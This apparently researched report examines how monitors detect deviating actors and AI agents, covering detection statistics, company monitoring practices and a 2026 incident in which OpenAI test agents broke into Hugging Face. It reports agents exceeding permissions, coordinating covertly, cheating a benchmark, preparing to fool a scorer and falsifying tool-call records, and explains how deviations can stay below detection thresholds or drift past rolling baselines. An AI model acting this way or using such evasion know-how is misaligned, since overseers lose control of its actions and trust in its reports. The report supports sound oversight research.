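For a miss rate of 1 percent, *n* has to be about ln(100)/*D*, or 4,800 sessions. The number depends heavily on the size of the deviation:

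| Suspect's rate (normal rate: 1%) | *D* | Sessions for a 1% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25% | 0.00027 | 17,000 |
| 1.5% | 0.00096 | 4,800 |
| 2% | 0.0031 | 1,500 |
| 10% | 0.071 | 65 |

Stein's lemma describes the trend for very large *n* and leaves out smaller terms that depend on the false positive rate. A direct calculation for the 1.5 percent suspect, allowing 1 percent false positives as well as 1 percent misses, shows that about 10,600 sessions are needed. Over that many sessions, a normal user would perform the action about 106 times and the suspect about 159 times, and a threshold of about 130 separates them.

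Reducing the false positive rate 10,000-fold, from 1 percent to one in a million, would take only a little more than twice as many sessions, about 24,000. A monitor that has time to wait can therefore be very reliable. The office thief is even easier to detect. After ten days, a monitor that adds up the daily counts can bring the sum of its two error rates below 2 percent, although it would often miss the theft if it looked at only one day.

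These calculations favor the monitor because they assume that it knows which action to count and how often the suspect performs it. A monitor that tracked 1,000 unrelated actions, each with a 1 percent false positive rate, would raise about ten false alerts on an ordinary account, so it would need stricter thresholds. The calculations also assume that the monitor can link all the sessions to one actor, which is hard if a bot uses many internet addresses.

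Observing more of an account's sessions doesn't help if the baseline is too broad. If some ordinary users perform an action in 0.5 percent of their sessions and others in 2 percent, an account with a rate of 1.5 percent is within the normal range, however precisely the monitor measures it. The monitor would need a baseline for that account.

### How much deviation can stay hidden

The longer a monitor observes an imitator, the less often the imitator can deviate without being detected. The mathematics for calculating this limit comes from steganography, which hides a message in something innocent such as a photograph, and from covert communication, which hides the fact that anyone is transmitting.

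For small deviations, relative entropy is proportional to the square of the deviation:

*D* ≈ ½ *J* δ²

Here δ is the change in how often the action occurs. *J*, the Fisher information, measures how easily such a change can be detected from the data, and equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) for an action with probability *p*. Halving a small δ cuts the evidence per session to a quarter, so the monitor needs about four times as many sessions.

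If the imitator adds *m* extra actions over *n* sessions, δ is *m*/*n*, and the total evidence is

*nD* ≈ ½ *J* *m*²/*n*

This stays constant if *m* grows in proportion to the square root of *n*. By Pinsker's inequality, *V* ≤ √(*nD*/2), the total variation distance then stays small, so even the best monitor does little better than guessing.

An action that occurs in 1 percent of normal sessions will occur about 100 times in 10,000 sessions, with a standard deviation of about 10. Two extra occurrences are too few to distinguish from chance variation. In a million sessions, the action will occur about 10,000 times, with a standard deviation of about 100, so 20 extra occurrences are equally hard to notice. An imitator can therefore hide ten times as many deviations in a hundred times as many sessions, but the share of sessions with a hidden deviation is a tenth as large.

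Researchers call this the square-root law. *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (Ker, 2010) gives a simple version for an image made of *n* independent black or white pixels, *m* of which carry a hidden message. As *n* grows, a detector that just counts the white pixels becomes arbitrarily accurate if *m* grows faster than √*n*, but the performance of every possible detector approaches that of guessing if *m* grows more slowly than √*n*.

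Bash and colleagues proved a similar law for radio. A sender can hide on the order of √*n* bits in *n* uses of a noisy channel. If the sender transmits more than that, either a listener who only measures the signal's power will detect the transmission, or the intended receiver will be unable to read it reliably.

Ker's simple version of the square root law assumes that pixels are independent, but Filler, Ker and Fridrich extended it in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* (2009) to sequences in which each element depends on the one before. Bash and colleagues assume that the sender and receiver share a secret. Both laws also assume that the deviations are of a kind that normally occurs. If an action never occurs in normal behavior, a single occurrence exposes the actor. The attack that Wagner and Soto first tried to hide had this problem, because it needed three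 system calls that the baseline ruled out.

The square-root law also requires everything other than the deviations to be genuine. In a photograph, the unaltered pixels came from a camera. A bot that generates all its mouse movements from a slightly inaccurate model of people deviates with every movement, so *D* doesn't shrink over time. Stein's lemma then applies, and long enough observation will expose the bot. The square-root law better describes an actor that does real work nearly all the time and deviates occasionally.

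#### Monitoring without a fixed end

A company usually monitors continuously, without choosing *n* in advance. A standard method, CuSum, keeps a running total of the evidence for *Q* over *P*, never lets the total fall below zero, and raises an alarm when it crosses a threshold. Let γ be the average number of observations between false alarms. For a fixed deviation and a large γ, the delay before detection is approximately

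ln(γ)/*D*′

where *D*′ is the relative entropy with *P* and *Q* swapped, about 0.0011 for the 1.5 percent suspect. Making false alarms ten times rarer therefore adds only about 2,100 sessions to the delay.

*Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (Ramtin, Nain and Towsley, 2026) studies an adversary who knows γ and chooses a deviation based on it. If the adversary makes the relative entropy proportional to 1/γ, the detection delay grows in proportion to γ rather than to log γ. By the time the monitor catches the adversary, the monitor would probably have raised a false alarm even if no adversary had been present.

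To achieve this, the adversary has to do less with each action. Ramtin and colleagues also calculated the total damage before detection. If the damage per action is proportional to the size of the deviation, their formula limits the total to the order of √γ, the square-root law again. They assume the monitor has an exact description of the adversary's behavior in advance, so a real monitor would allow more damage.

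### Who knows the baseline

An imitator who knows the baseline exactly can escape the square-root law. In steganography, a sender who can perfectly match the distribution of ordinary images can hide an amount of data proportional to *n*. The law applies when the sender's knowledge is imperfect and the detector's is perfect. In *The Square Root Law in Stegosystems with Imperfect Information* (2010), Ker found a parallel law for detectors with imperfect knowledge.

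Filler and colleagues think perfect steganography is unlikely ever to exist for complex material such as digital photographs, because neither side knows the distribution completely. The same is probably true of how people or agents behave over a long period. Incomplete knowledge also limits the imitator in the radio case, where a sender who doesn't know any lower limit for the noise at the listener's end can hide only an amount that grows more slowly than √*n*.

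Experiments on images partly support the law. Ker, Pevný and colleagues tested three real hiding methods for *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008), and Ker reports that the detectors of the time performed as the law predicted. More recent work shows that an imitator can sometimes do better than the law predicts. In *Secure Payload Scaling in Detector-Informed Batch Steganography* (2025), Dworetzky and Fridrich simulated a sender who used a detector to decide how to spread a message over as many as 4,096 images. They held the average of the false positive and miss rates at 20 percent.

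When the sender had the same detector as the opponent and used the more cautious of two ways of spreading the message, the amount hidden in *n* images grew roughly as *n*^0.8. At that rate, a hundred times as many images can hide about 40 times as much, rather than the ten times predicted by the square-root law. The researchers attribute the difference to images that can be changed while barely affecting the detector's score. The law assumes that no substantial share of the material can be changed this way. Detectors that monitored system calls but ignored their arguments had a similar weakness.

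When the detectors differed, the exponent ranged from 0.50 to 0.83 with the cautious method and fell as low as 0.13 with the other. The hidden amount usually grew more slowly even when the opponent's detector was weaker than the sender's. Dworetzky and Fridrich therefore advise the opponent to keep the detector secret and make it different from any the sender might have. The experiment was about images, so it only indirectly supports the advice to keep an agent monitor's thresholds secret.

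### Rare harm and false alerts

All these results describe how well a monitor distinguishes normal from imitated behavior. They don't say what share of its alerts will be real, which also depends on the base rate. If *b* is the base rate and *s* the share of harmful cases the monitor catches, the share of alerts that are real, called precision, is

*bs* / (*bs* + (1 − *b*)α)

Suppose a company has 10 million sessions, of which 10 are harmful. Its monitor catches 90 percent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 1,000 is real. Catching every harmful session would add one true alert, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01 percent would remove about 9,000 false ones. For half the alerts to be real, the monitor would have to wrongly flag only about one in a million harmless sessions.

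The total variation bound limits a monitor to catching at most α + *V* of the harmful sessions. Catching 90 percent with almost no false positives therefore requires a *V* of about 0.9, which means harmful sessions would have to look almost entirely different from normal ones. A monitor can reach that accuracy by watching one actor for thousands of sessions, but not by judging sessions one at a time when an imitator has made them look ordinary.

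Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to a small computer network that produced a million log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting about ten records. Even a monitor that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alerts to be real. With 100 false alarms a day and two real ones, only 2 percent of alerts would be real. Axelsson expected staff to stop responding in that case, but did not test this. The arithmetic holds for any monitor with the same rates.

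Recent tests of AI monitors show the same effect. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors for agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scored a hijacked run higher than a harmless one 88 percent of the time. But at a threshold meant to catch 80 percent of attacks, only 7.6 percent of its alerts were real when 2 percent of runs were attacks, and only 0.4 percent were real when 0.1 percent of runs were attacks.

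Precision also depended on the mix of harmless runs. At the 2 percent base rate, 11.7 percent of alerts were correct when the harmless runs were ordinary, and 3.9 percent when they were hard to distinguish from attacks. One simple detector based on word frequencies did much better, with more than half its alerts correct at that base rate.

Test results can hide this problem because tests usually contain far more harmful cases than real use does. The activation-based monitor in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* had a precision of 97 to 99 percent on a test set in which 87 percent of the runs were failures. It caught 63 percent of failures and had a false positive rate of 10 percent. At those rates, its precision would fall to 25 percent if one run in 20 failed and to 6 percent if one in 100 did. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of whether monitors can predict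 harmful behavior, therefore also reports precision at a base rate chosen to resemble real use.

Operators can set the threshold by how many alerts their staff can review, as *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) recommends. But some judging monitors score runs on a coarse scale. If such a monitor gives the highest score to 0.5 percent of harmless runs, every threshold that flags anything has a false positive rate of at least 0.5 percent. In the example above, that is about 50,000 false alerts.

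### What the limits leave out

Stein's lemma and the square-root law limit an actor who deviates repeatedly, but not one who commits a single harmful act that looks like ordinary work. A thief who needs only one file can open it during a normal day without adding to the count of deviations. The square-root law allows an actor to hide 20 extra actions in a million sessions, which is more than such a thief needs.

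*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a simple model of this situation. An AI with harmful aims can comply with its instructions, openly defect, or pretend, which means serving its own aims only in ways that carry no risk of detection. The evaluator observes the same thing whether the AI complies or pretends, so no rule based on that observation can distinguish the two. Repeating the observation doesn't help, because *V* and *D* are both 0.

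The limits on the monitor also apply only to the evidence it records. If the monitor gains a source of evidence that the imitator doesn't control, *P* and *Q* become distributions over the old and new evidence together, and *V* may be much larger. For example, when an agent reports booking a flight, the monitor could check the airline's database.

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this point for tests of whether an AI is hiding an ability. No test of behavior can detect an exact imitation of a weaker model. But if a model controls one channel of evidence and the evaluator checks it against channels the model can't influence, the model can hide only what those other channels also fail to reveal. A model's chain of thought may not be an independent channel, because the model writes it. Adding another monitor helps only if it can distinguish cases that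 the existing monitors can't, so ten monitors that read the same transcript and miss the same details can distinguish no more cases than one.

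## How companies monitor AI agents at work

A company that runs AI agents can choose what evidence its monitor records, and that choice affects what the monitor can distinguish. Amazon and Salesforce mostly count business agents' actions, such as database queries, and compare the counts with a baseline. OpenAI and Anthropic have language models read the transcripts of agents that work inside their own companies.

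### Counting what business agents do

Amazon Web Services (AWS) publishes advice for companies that run agents on its cloud. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* recommends recording an agent's work for two to four weeks to establish a baseline. The measurements include how many rounds of reasoning the agent goes through, which tools it picks, how often it finishes a task and how often it passes a case to a person.

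Other measurements depend on the agent's job. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests counting outgoing e-mails for a customer-support agent, commands for a coding agent, and database queries for a data-analysis agent. A support agent that suddenly retrieved many customers' records would stand out, but the same number of retrievals might be routine for a data-analysis agent.

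AWS also recommends that software stop an agent automatically when it detects a severe anomaly. The software saves a copy of the agent's memory and open sessions, withdraws its credentials and notifies the systems that depend on it. Without the credential step, the agent could restart with the same permissions. AWS aims to complete these steps within minutes. That limits harm that builds up over hours, but an agent that deletes an entire environment, as one did at AWS in December 2025, could finish before it is stopped.

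### How slow drift becomes normal

An agent's legitimate work changes when its developer updates the model or the company gains customers. AWS warns that a baseline fixed at deployment will eventually make every day look anomalous. It therefore recommends a rolling baseline, which drops old records as new ones come in. It might cover a week for an agent still under development and a month or more for a stable one.

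NIST warned in 2007 that such a baseline can absorb an intruder's activity if it grows slowly enough. Suppose a support agent retrieves an average of 100 customer records a day, with a standard deviation of 10. The monitor alerts when a day's count is three standard deviations above the average of the previous 28 days. The agent's typical count then starts rising by one record a day.

| Day | Typical count | Average of previous 28 days | Rolling alert line | Alert line with a fixed baseline |
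|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 130 | 130 |
| 30 | 130 | 116 | 154 | 130 |
| 100 | 200 | 186 | 224 | 130 |
| 200 | 300 | 286 | 324 | 130 |

After 100 days, the agent retrieves twice as many records as it did at the start, but a typical day has never crossed the rolling line. The average is only 14.5 records behind the current count. The growth also raises the standard deviation of the counts in the window from 10 to almost 13, which moves the line further away.

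Chance variation would still push the count over the line about one day in 120, or around three times a year, and a busy analyst could easily dismiss those alerts. A shorter window would make the growth even harder to detect, since a seven-day average is only four records behind. Faster growth is easier to catch. If the count rose by ten records a day, it would typically cross the line on the fourth day, before the average had risen much.

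In this example, the typical count reaches the fixed threshold after 30 days but never reaches the rolling one, although AWS presents rolling baselines as a way to catch drift that fixed thresholds miss. Rolling baselines can do that if the fixed threshold is very loose. Keeping a long-term reference beside the rolling baseline, as Sharif's draft prescribes, would reveal the doubling. AWS also advises companies to display model and configuration changes next to the measurements. A steady rise that matches no known change would then be worth investigating, though it might still have a harmless cause, such as customer growth.

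Salesforce's *Forensic Behavioral Analysis*, a guide to monitoring the accounts of employees and AI agents, suggests resetting a user's baseline when their role changes. This prevents false alerts about the new work, but the monitor then has little to compare that work with until it collects new records.

In the guide's invented example, an employee who plans to take customer data to a new employer suddenly views far more of it than usual. She also opens a type of record her account has never opened before. Salesforce treats that as a separate warning sign. It doesn't depend on volume, so taking the data more slowly would not avoid it.

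### Salesforce's 30 alerts a day

Salesforce's customers build their own agents on a platform called Agentforce. *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, a talk that two Salesforce security employees gave at a security conference in March (Rittinghouse and Huang, 2026), described how the company monitors these agents. They reported that more than 12,000 agents were active each day and received about 1.8 million prompts, from which the monitor produced fewer than 30 alerts that needed investigation.

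*1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts* describes how Salesforce monitors AI agents by recording what they do. Salesforce doesn't read the prompts, because they are its customers' data. The monitor counts database calls and measures how much of the available data a session accesses. It also checks how rarely agents use the fields the session accesses and whether those fields contain personal information. It compares each session with baselines for the user, the agent and the customer's organization.

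The speakers found that baselines for agents produced fewer false positives than baselines for users, because agents behave more predictably than people. This is plausible for agents that do one job for one business but may not hold for agents with open-ended work.

Scoring the complexity of database queries failed as a way to detect thieves, because the agents write the queries and the scores mostly reflected how each agent was designed. The team had built the scoring tool because it expected thieves to write complicated queries.

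Thirty alerts in 1.8 million prompts is one per 60,000. Even if every alert were false, the monitor would wrongly flag less than 0.002 percent of prompts. The rate per session would be higher, because a session can contain many prompts. A security team can realistically investigate 30 alerts a day.

The figure doesn't show how much abuse the monitor missed. If 300 sessions in a day were abusive and each of the 30 alerts covered one session, the monitor would miss at least 270 abusive sessions. A monitor that picked 30 sessions at random would achieve the same ratio. The number of alerts also depends partly on how many a team wants, since the speakers advised teams to tune a monitor to that volume.

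Salesforce was still working out which past alerts had been correct, so the talk gave no precision figure either. The company planned to have an internal team attack the system before letting it stop agents automatically. Those attacks should provide some evidence about what the system misses.

The monitor also took 12 to 24 hours to detect anomalies, and new agents caused extra alerts for about their first 14 days.

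### Combining the two kinds of monitor

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that uses fast statistical models to look for outliers in AI agents' logs. A slower analysis then examines the flagged sessions and produces a verdict with an explanation, and a third layer looks at individual tool calls. The service looks for problems such as misuse of tools, abuse of privileges and agents that abandon their assigned role. It runs after the fact so that it doesn't slow the agents down.

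The second layer can distinguish complicated but legitimate work from unauthorized work, and running it only on flagged sessions saves money. But it never examines sessions the first layer misses, including those in which an agent stays within the baseline. If the statistical models flag 60 percent of harmful sessions and the second layer correctly identifies 90 percent of those, the service catches 54 percent. Google's overview gives no error rates for any layer.

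### OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents

OpenAI has a model read nearly all of its internal coding agents' transcripts, whether or not they look unusual. These agents are a sensitive case because some can inspect the documentation and code of the company's safeguards and may try to change those safeguards. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026 and covered 99.9 percent of internal coding traffic. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups.

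The monitor receives the full conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool results. It assigns a category and a severity level within 30 minutes of the end of a session, and it passes suspicious cases to human reviewers. In one case, an agent received an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, some of them disguised, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI concluded that the agent's instructions had encouraged this behavior and rewrote them, after which similar incidents became rarer but didn't stop.

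Over five months, the monitor read tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, and many of those came from OpenAI staff testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for conduct such as coherent scheming, where a model consistently pursues a hidden goal.

If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor raised at most one moderate alert per 20,000 runs. These alerts gave OpenAI specific problems to fix. The absence of top-level alerts is hard to interpret without knowing how often the monitor misses serious cases, and OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure the miss rate on real traffic. If four serious cases had occurred, a monitor that catches half of such cases would miss all four about 6 percent of the time, and one that catches a tenth would miss all four about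 66 percent of the time, assuming each miss is independent of the others.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor made no errors in a test where agents tried to sabotage code changes, though it said the test was easier than real use in several respects. The monitor had also flagged every incident that employees reported independently. This doesn't establish a low miss rate for all misconduct, because employees are more likely to notice obvious cases, which are probably also the easiest for a monitor to catch.

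In October, OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) described a system with more layers. It starts with activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. Then a model reviews the activity, an agent investigates, a further automated investigation follows, and people respond.

### When a model judges copies of itself

OpenAI used its most capable models as monitors, so a model could be judging another copy of itself. When the company published its account in March, a reader objected that a scheming model might not report its copy. The reader added that monitoring is needed because people don't yet trust these models.

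The OpenAI researcher who had announced the monitor agreed that collusion was a concern and said the company needed to watch for it and measure it. He gave two reasons for using the strongest models anyway. First, several monitors, including older models, checked each run. Second, the misconduct OpenAI had found so far came mostly from models that went to extremes to finish their task or appear to finish it.

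For now, the second reason is a fair answer to the fear of collusion. An agent that breaks a rule to finish a repair does so because the repair is its task, and a copy whose task is to find broken rules has no reason to protect it. The answer would no longer hold if models developed lasting goals that their copies shared.

Copies of a model can also make the same mistake without colluding. A model that takes a shortcut when writing code may also approve that shortcut when reviewing code. Older models could help if their judgments differ, but they may also be worse at interpreting a newer agent's actions.

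Another reader asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it. The researcher replied that a model would first have to devise such an attack, and that current models would probably reveal the plan in their chain of thought. He also said testing the monitor against attacks was a high priority. His argument depends on how much access to the agent's reasoning improves monitoring.

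### Stronger monitors, stronger agents and access to reasoning

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measured that gain in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). An agent received an ordinary software or research task and a side task to carry out without alerting a monitor. The side tasks included copying a line of text into a file, installing a program with a known security flaw and solving a mathematical puzzle. The monitor saw the main task and the transcript, but not the instructions for the side task. It estimated the probability that the agent was doing something other than the main task.

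METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5 percent of innocent runs. It then averaged the results of all the monitors, weak and strong, on runs in which the agent had completed the side task.

| Agent | Caught without access to its reasoning | Caught with access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% |

These are METR's corrected figures from July 2026. The earlier figures put the gain for GPT-5 at 58 percentage points instead of 28. The gain for Claude may be smaller because METR had only summaries of its reasoning. The two rows also cover different sets of runs, so they don't show that one model is easier to monitor than the other.

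METR found that more capable monitors caught more, and that more capable agents escaped detection more often. It measured capability by time horizon, the length of task a model can complete, expressed as the time a person would need. When monitors didn't have access to the agent's reasoning, the ratio of the agent's time horizon to the monitor's helped predict how often the agent would succeed unnoticed. This supports OpenAI's choice to use its strongest models as monitors. However, if a company's agent is already its most capable model, the company can only get a stronger monitor by using an outside model.

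Some monitors detected the relevant action but did not treat it as suspicious. GPT-4o detected that an agent had run a tool that looks for security weaknesses, but judged that the scan might be part of the assigned work. GPT-5 flagged nearly every run with that side task.

GPT-5 mostly missed side tasks that the agent could solve in its reasoning, leaving only a short note in a file. METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could recognize these from actions alone. But GPT-5 also made more obvious mistakes. In one run, the agent wrote a required phrase into its notes, searched for it and then wrote it again. A GPT-5 monitor that couldn't see the agent's reasoning put the probability of a side task at 3 percent, below its 12 percent threshold for an alert.

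METR describes the work as early. It used only six main tasks and nine side tasks, and some weaker monitors failed because the transcripts were too long for them. Nobody had trained the agents to conceal their work, and most acted quite suspiciously, so a better-prepared agent might escape detection more often. The thresholds were also imprecise, because 5 percent of the 120 innocent runs is only six runs.

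A false positive rate of 5 percent would also be far too high for a company's daily work. A monitor from METR's tests would probably catch less if it were tuned to raise as few alerts as OpenAI's.

### What the published figures leave out

GovAI, an AI governance research organization, reviewed what companies disclose about monitors that read transcripts after the fact and found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had published anything. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might attempt. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* concludes that outsiders can't judge from the published information how well either system works.

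Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag a synthetic attack. But later filters can discard a flagged transcript before a person sees it, and Anthropic doesn't report how many attacks reach human review. GovAI's objection to OpenAI's evidence is that matching employees' reports means little if employees notice only obvious misconduct. It recommends that companies:

- report what share of their models' output they monitor, for each type of deployment
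- report what share of synthetic attacks the system sends to human reviewers
- report what share of those attacks the reviewers escalate
- report how long detection takes
- make synthetic attacks resemble real ones

The first three figures should be considered together because they multiply. If a company monitors 90 percent of its agents' output, the system sends reviewers 80 percent of the attacks in that output, and the reviewers escalate 90 percent of those, the company would act on about 65 percent of attacks. This estimate is only meaningful if the company follows the fifth recommendation, because a monitor might catch every crude attack in a test and miss a subtle one in real use.

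A coverage figure also depends on what a company counts. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe an outside exercise at OpenAI in July and August 2026, intended partly to estimate what share of agent activity the company monitored. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), METR estimated that share at roughly 75 to 94 percent of internal agent traffic. OpenAI's 99.9 percent referred to coding traffic in March, so the two figures don't necessarily contradict each other. But a reader who saw only the 99.9 percent figure could easily have assumed that OpenAI monitored almost everything its agents did. OpenAI says it has since fixed all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but METR has not checked this.

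### METR's judgment for February and March 2026

METR had also tested monitoring from inside Anthropic. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a researcher standing in for a model got past the existing monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also read the planning notes. METR therefore thought that models of the time would find it very hard to fool the monitors, because the models needed written reasoning for difficult tasks. This inference depends on the reasoning remaining informative, and METR took into account the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

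The exercise contributed to a wider assessment of agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without people's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust. METR judged that the agents could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating.

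METR found that the companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but that they varied in quality and could be disabled or fooled. Agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

METR had far more access than most outsiders, including to the models' raw chains of thought. But the companies could withdraw without public notice and could remove non-public information about themselves. METR also says it left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions. It expected rogue deployments to become considerably more robust in the following months. It finished the assessment before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging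 Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

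## The 2026 Hugging Face break-in: alerts that did not stop it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Nobody had told them to attack it. They were looking for a way to cheat on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack on a particular program. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without access to the internet. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5 percent ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

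Two weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's security software had raised an alert about agents in the same test. The incident is therefore evidence about how people handle alerts as well as about what software can detect.

### Alerts before and after the break-in

The agents downloaded software packages from a shared server inside OpenAI. In May, some of them discovered that they could also use it to leave notes for one another. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives this sequence of events:

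| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 to 26 | Exchanged notes on the package server during training, then reached the internet through it | Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the notes and some forbidden internet access |
| June 26 and 27 | Took administrator control of the server | A security tool flagged a sweep of the internal network, and staff let the test continue |
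| July 4 to 6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | An alert led staff to the takeover, and they rebuilt the server and blocked the route the agents had used |
| July 7 and 8 | Found another way onto the internet and started a new message board | Hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 11 to 13 | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI reports no alert |
| July 19 | Attacked OpenAI's own research computers | An alert led staff to stop the tests |
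| July 20 | | Staff linked the agents to the break-in |

The staff who investigated the June 27 alert traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run didn't need to stop.

The repair on July 5 and 6 addressed the server's flaws but not the agents' habit of working together. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board at that time or understand why the messages mattered. The June investigators' findings had apparently not reached them.

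Hugging Face discovered the break-in itself and announced it on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The July 19 alert concerned a separate attack, which OpenAI says played no part in the break-in. While investigating that attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. OpenAI might have learned of its connection to the break-in without the separate attack, since Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

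Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and failed to alert the researchers running the test. This fairly describes July 11 to 13, but in June the security tool did detect the agents, and people decided to let them continue.

### Why hacking looked normal

OpenAI doesn't explain the June decision, but the most likely reason is that the agents had been assigned to hack. A network sweep checks many addresses to see which services respond, and it is a common early step in an attack. It would be alarming from an office computer but less so from an agent taking a hacking test, so it may have seemed harmless once staff had traced it to ExploitGym.

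The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had the same difficulty that month. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on simulated networks. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

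AISI's technical report, as quoted in *Six results from building agent containment*, says live monitoring of such tests is difficult because "both expected and unauthorized behaviors" can involve offensive hacking. A monitor that looks for hacking would flag nearly every run, including those that follow the rules.

AISI discovered the activity on July 28, up to three days after it began, because its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour. The agent had used Tor to get around some restrictions on the site that hosted the software project. The Tor traffic was an incidental signal, because an agent that didn't need to get around those restrictions could have done the same harm without it.

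A monitor can distinguish authorized from unauthorized hacking better by an action's target than by its type. OpenAI had assigned each agent one program to attack, and sweeping the surrounding network was not part of that task. A monitor with a list of permitted targets could flag anything outside it, even if the technique was typical. This is harder when agents have wide access. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access to let them download tools, so going online was not itself a violation.

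No one had assigned an attack on Hugging Face's servers, so the same kind of conduct was abnormal there. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an anomaly monitor in which language models search security records for real threats among the routine noise. It detected the break-in because several signals occurred together. But detection was slow compared with the agents, which spread through several groups of servers over a weekend before Hugging Face shut them out on July 13. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

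The look-alike problem then hindered Hugging Face's own investigation. When its staff asked commercial AI models to analyze the attack records, the models' safety filters blocked these legitimate requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could run on their own computers.

### Agents that prepared for a scorer nobody ran

OpenAI invited outside researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, to study how the agents had behaved. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had used the new message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. They also found that about 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never took part.

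Impossible tasks caused much of this. According to OpenAI, ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. Those 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task without solving it. They could have submitted those answers for full marks. They held back because they had read the ExploitGym paper and wrongly concluded that OpenAI was running an automated scorer that would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained an answer improperly.

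From the evening of July 9 until the break-in, most of the activity on the message board was aimed at finding ways to fool this imagined scorer. Wijk and colleagues had a language model examine the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The model classified 97 of them as interested in information about the scorer or access to it, though the researchers did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

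The agents had therefore worked out what a monitor might look for and begun to prepare for it without being told to. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn how the scoring worked, much as a bot operator might sacrifice an account to test a detector. One of these experiments revealed the first part of the command that started the scoring program.

The agents expected a strict scorer but cheated anyway. This expectation gave them a reason to attack Hugging Face, where they hoped to learn how the scorer worked.

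The agents also misjudged which evidence mattered. They seemed to assume that the scorer would read their actions but not their chain of thought. A search of all the transcripts found no agent trying to disguise its reasoning to fool the scorer. One agent wrote that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and its peers were doing it, so "We should continue." A monitor with access to this reasoning would have had much clearer evidence than one with access only to a network sweep.

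The search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person to what was happening, but none that did.

### Falsified records

Some agents learned to falsify the results of their tool calls, so that a transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. In one, the agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL" and then paused, but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" and no pause.

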